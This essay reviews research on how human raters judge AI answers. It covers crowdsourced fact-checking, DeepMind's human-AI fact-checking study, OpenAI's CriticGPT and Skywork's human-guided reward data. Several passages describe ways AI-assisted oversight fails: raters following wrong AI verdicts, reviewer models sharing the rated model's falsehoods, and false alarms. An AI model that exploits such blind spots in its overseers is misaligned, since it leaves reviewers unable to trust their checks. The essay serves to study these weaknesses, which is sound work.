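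Each worker judged nine of these statements and two control statements, one obviously true and one obviously false. They had to support every judgment with a web page, using a search engine that left out the fact-checkers' own sites so that nobody could look up the verdict. Ten workers judged each statement on each of three scales, which had 3, 6 and 101 levels. The researchers paid $1.50 for the set and aimed for at least $7.25 an hour, so they expected it to take about 12 minutes, or roughly one minute per statement.

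The workers agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict, with scores of 0.07 to 0.13 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Averages of ten workers' ratings were more useful and generally rose with the professionals' ratings. The workers couldn't reliably separate neighboring levels, such as PolitiFact's "false" and "pants on fire". When the researchers merged PolitiFact's six levels into two, the truer statements had clearly higher averages on every scale.

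Roitero and colleagues conclude that a crowd can tell true statements from false ones with good accuracy. But we can't tell from a difference between two groups' averages how many individual statements the crowd would get wrong. Every worker had the search engine, so we can't tell from the study how much it helped.

Liberal workers matched the professionals' verdicts better than conservative workers did, and opponents of a wall on the Mexican border did better than its supporters. Party identification and education made no significant difference.

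Averaging more people's ratings can't fully replace knowledge of the subject. In *Investigating “Who” in the Crowdsourcing of News Credibility* (2020), Bhuiyan, Zhang and colleagues had 49 students and 26 Upwork freelancers rate the credibility of 50 articles about climate. The average rating from 15 of them correlated at about 0.85 with the ratings of three journalists, but at only about 0.7 with those of three climate scientists. Averaging 25 raters didn't raise the correlation with the scientists. The journalists' ratings correlated with the scientists' at only 0.77.

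A politician's statement is easier to check than most chatbot answers. It is usually one sentence, someone has already picked it out to check, and newspapers have often covered the subject. Someone rating a chatbot has to find the doubtful claims in a long answer, then weigh accuracy against tone and helpfulness in a single choice. Developers usually collect one rating per comparison instead of ten. Search may hardly help on the hardest questions, as the non-experts in GPQA found.

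### Dividing the work by the AI's confidence

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether people and an AI could check facts better together than either could alone. They used 1,918 sentences from answers Gemini gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three raters specially trained in fact-checking had judged each sentence, and the majority verdict counted as correct. The participants came from Prolific and had no such training.

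The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that had learned from human demonstrations. It worked in five steps:

1. It split the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searched the web for evidence for and against each claim.
3. It selected word-for-word quotes from the pages it found.
4. It explained whether the quotes supported each claim.
5. It gave a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence.

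The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times per sentence, threw out runs with formatting errors, and used the most common verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of remaining runs with that verdict. If the verdict was "accurate" in 30 of 33 remaining runs, the confidence was 91%. The AI was right more often when its confidence was higher.

If the confidence was above 62%, the researchers accepted the AI's verdict. They gave the other 280 sentences, about one in seven, to people.

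| Who judged | Correct, all 1,918 sentences | Correct, the 280 low-confidence sentences |
|---|---|---|
| People, by majority vote | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| AI, with people judging the 280 | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% | 84.5% |

An appendix gives the accuracy of people alone as 84.7% instead of 80.6%, which is still below the AI's. The combination did better because people and the AI each judged the sentences they were better at. The AI was right on about 92% of the sentences above the threshold, and people were 11 points more accurate than the AI on the rest.

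The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, so the combined results may be slightly overstated. The AI dates from 2024, and untrained people would probably do better than a current model on fewer sentences.

### Help that misled raters

Jain and colleagues also tested nine kinds of help on the sentences the AI was unsure about. Different groups of raters saw different combinations of the AI's search results, quotes, reasoning, verdicts and confidence. One group saw an argument that the sentence was accurate and an argument that it wasn't. The researchers warned all the raters that the AI could be wrong.

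The table shows how often individual raters were right on the 280 sentences. The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row and the AI's accuracy.

| Help shown | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

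Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts tended to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. Seeing a verdict and confidence score without the reasoning also made them trust the AI too much. The verdict alone seemed to do some harm too, but the effect could be due to chance. Search results without selected quotes made little difference, and neither did the opposing cases, perhaps because raters ignored the long text.

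Only search results and quotes together helped raters when the AI was right without hurting them when it was wrong. Raters had to draw their own conclusions from the quotes, and the quotes may have been useful even where the AI had misread them.

When raters trust an AI assistant too much, their scattered mistakes can become systematic. Suppose raters comparing a correct answer with a wrong one pick the correct one as often as the raters in the table were right when the AI was wrong. If the assistant shows them only quotes, they pick the correct answer 64% of the time, and the reward model learns to score it 0.58 higher than the wrong one. If the assistant also shows its reasoning and verdicts, they pick the correct answer 45% of the time, and the reward model learns to score the wrong answer 0.20 higher.

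The benefit of the quotes is less certain than the harm from the verdicts. Only one of the nine kinds of help significantly improved overall accuracy, and even if none of them worked, there would be up to a one in five chance of at least one looking that good. In a later round, after the raters had gained experience, quotes no longer made a significant difference. Raters without help were right on 74.1% of the 280 sentences, while the AI's full output, including its confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%.

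Practice probably also explains part of the 91.3% in the earlier table, since people from earlier rounds could take part again. When the researchers combined the AI with practiced raters, they got 90.3% if the raters had no help and 90.5% if they had quotes. Across all the sentences, individual raters without help improved from 75.1% accuracy in the first round to 82.7% in the last. A company might therefore gain more by keeping its raters longer than by giving them an assistant.

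Some raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their judgments right. The bonus didn't significantly improve overall accuracy, and it didn't stop them from following the AI's mistakes.

Every kind of help slowed raters down. On the difficult sentences, they averaged about 14 judgments an hour, or a little over four minutes each. At that speed, a GlobalLogic rater with 15 minutes per task could check three or four difficult sentences, with no time left to read the rest of the answer.

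### CriticGPT and code review

OpenAI had tried a different kind of assistant in 2024, a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT that was trained to critique code written by ChatGPT. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) compared it with contractors from the group that had helped train ChatGPT. Half of these contractors had at least five years of Python programming experience. They could run the code and consult manuals, and typically spent about 50 minutes on a review.

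The researchers paid contractors to hide subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT and describe each one, so that the mistakes would be known in advance. They asked the contractors to check that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The bugs worked like control questions, but were much harder than typical control questions.

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of these bugs than the human reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because people wrote shorter reviews. Some reviewers also didn't know the Python libraries involved, and some bugs were very hard to find. CriticGPT had an advantage in this test because it had trained mostly on bugs that contractors had hidden in the same way.

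OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) also used bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself and that a rater had already caught. On these, people working with CriticGPT wrote more thorough critiques than people working alone. Other trainers preferred the assisted critiques more than 60% of the time. However, CriticGPT reported imaginary bugs and trivial faults much more often than people did. People working with it removed some of these false alarms, but their critiques were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own.

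CriticGPT also found problems in data that OpenAI had already used. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called "flawless", most of which didn't involve code. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater gave "flawless" answers a substantially lower rating only 6% of the time.

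Some of that difference may come from reviewers who believed false alarms, and CriticGPT had also picked out the suspicious answers beforehand. Still, the difference suggests that the first raters had missed many errors. McAleese and colleagues didn't test whether a chatbot trained on assisted ratings was better.

OpenAI said in 2024 that it was starting to build such critics into its rating work. It has since used a similar approach to check its own software. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that coding systems now produce more code than people can check thoroughly. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025), who also worked on CriticGPT, said that an AI reviews every proposed change to OpenAI's internal code. More than 80% of developers' reactions to its reviews are positive, but this doesn't show how many bugs the AI misses.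 Trębacz also warned that developers may rely on it too much.

### Extending a small set of human judgments

An AI can learn from a small number of careful ratings and judge the rest, rather than helping with every rating. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Skywork-Reward-V2* to train reward models at the Chinese company Skywork AI. They gathered 40 million pairs of answers from public datasets. More than 99% of the pairs contained text written by AI models, and many of the labels also came from AI.

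Fewer than 20 annotators checked a small part of this collection. For each pair, an AI first described the type of task and what a good answer should contain. The annotators had to use a search engine to check facts and have an AI run any code. They could also consult leading chatbots, but had to make the decision themselves. Each pair took ten seconds to five minutes to check and cost $0.10–0.70. They reportedly checked 2,000–3,000 pairs a week for nine months, which comes to about 80,000–120,000 pairs.

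The researchers then repeated a cycle eight times. They trained a reward model on AI-labeled pairs, tested it against the human judgments, and looked for new pairs similar to those it got wrong. Several AI models labeled the new pairs, using up to eight similar human-checked pairs as examples. Afterward, reward models and AI judges sorted the rest of the collection without further human work, which left 26 million pairs.

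An earlier version with 16 million pairs shows how much the selection mattered. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs brought almost no improvement. But a small reward model trained on about 290,000 selected pairs, 1.8% of the total, beat the best earlier public model, which was almost nine times its size. The next table gives average benchmark scores from the eight rounds.

| Data used for training | At the start | After eight rounds |
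|---|---|---|
| Unchecked pairs | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Pairs filtered by AI alone | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Pairs filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| The same, plus rejected pairs with their labels reversed | 73.0 | 83.0 |

A smaller experiment tested the annotators' tools. A reward model's score rose from 71.0 to 71.4 with pairs that people had checked without help, to 72.1 with pairs checked using the AI's descriptions, and to 74.2 with pairs checked using search engines, chatbots and the full set of rules. The three sets of pairs differed in quality by up to 0.6 points, so the smallest gain may be due to chance, but the largest isn't. Because the search engines, chatbots and rules were tested together, it's unclear which helped most.

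This result is more favorable to AI assistants than DeepMind's, but Skywork's annotators were trained, had strict instructions and could discard pairs they couldn't judge. They also concentrated on objective, uncontroversial questions. Liu, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may miss minority preferences. The method is therefore better suited to questions of fact than to the differences in values that PRISM recorded.

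### When the assistant shares the mistake

An AI assistant helps raters least when it has learned the same falsehood as the chatbot they are rating, which can happen when the two share a model or training. CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same partly trained model, and OpenAI's code reviewer is the same Codex model that writes the code. GlobalLogic's managers reportedly told raters to ask Gemini about answers from Gemini.

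Such an assistant can still catch slips, because a model may detect a bug in finished code that it didn't avoid while writing. But it will probably miss errors that come from something false it has learned. Suppose a chatbot makes 100 mistakes, and a rater alone would catch 30% of them and an assistant alone 60%. If they catch mistakes independently, together they catch 72. Now suppose half the mistakes come from falsehoods the assistant has also learned, so it catches none of those. The total falls to 51. If raters also trust whatever the assistant doesn't flag, and so catch only 10% of the shared mistakes, it falls to 41.

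An assistant from another company may help raters, but it won't be fully independent of the model being rated if both learned from much the same text. A search engine gives raters outside evidence, though they may still need expertise to tell whether that evidence answers the question.

False alarms are another problem. Suppose one answer in five is wrong, and the assistant flags 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the correct ones. Out of 100 answers, it flags 16 wrong ones and 16 correct ones. A rater who believes every warning will mark down a fifth of the correct answers, but if they ignore every warning, they get no benefit from the assistant. A programmer can often run the code to see which warnings are justified. But if the assistant claims that two drugs interact dangerously, someone without medical training may be no better at judging the warning than the original answer.

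McAleese and colleagues warn that AI critics may remove some human biases from the ratings but introduce new ones. OpenAI also concedes that some tasks may be too complex even for an expert with AI help.

### Replacing the rater

Developers can sometimes replace raters with automatic checks, as in mathematics and programming. These checks are fast and don't favor confident or well-formatted answers, but they apply only the criteria somebody has written down. A code test, for example, covers only the cases its author thought of.

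One of CriticGPT's examples shows how a test can miss an error. ChatGPT wrote a function meant to open files only in a folder called "/safedir". The function checked whether the file's location began with those characters, so it would also have accepted files in a folder called "/safedir-private". Tests with one file inside the folder and one in an unrelated folder would have passed. A reviewer who knew this common mistake would have noticed it, as CriticGPT did.

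An AI judge can replace raters where people have tested it on similar questions and found it more accurate than the raters. DeepMind's fact-checker met this condition on most sentences, but only because trained raters had supplied correct verdicts to test it against. AI judges seem stronger on facts than on preferences. Liu, Zeng and colleagues formed a panel from the AI models that had helped label their data. Where answers could be checked, the panel chose correctly 89.6% of the time, compared with 83.4% for their best standard reward model. In predicting people's votes, the panel scored 75.7%, slightly below the reward model's 77.3%.

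Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition more accurate than any AI about their own preferences, and that developers will need to keep asking them because values change. Even if AI models do all the rating, people still have to write the rules the models apply and check the results. The researchers expect this checking to become harder as models overtake the experts who supply the correct answers. There may already be no good way to collect correct answers in some subjects, such as moral reasoning.
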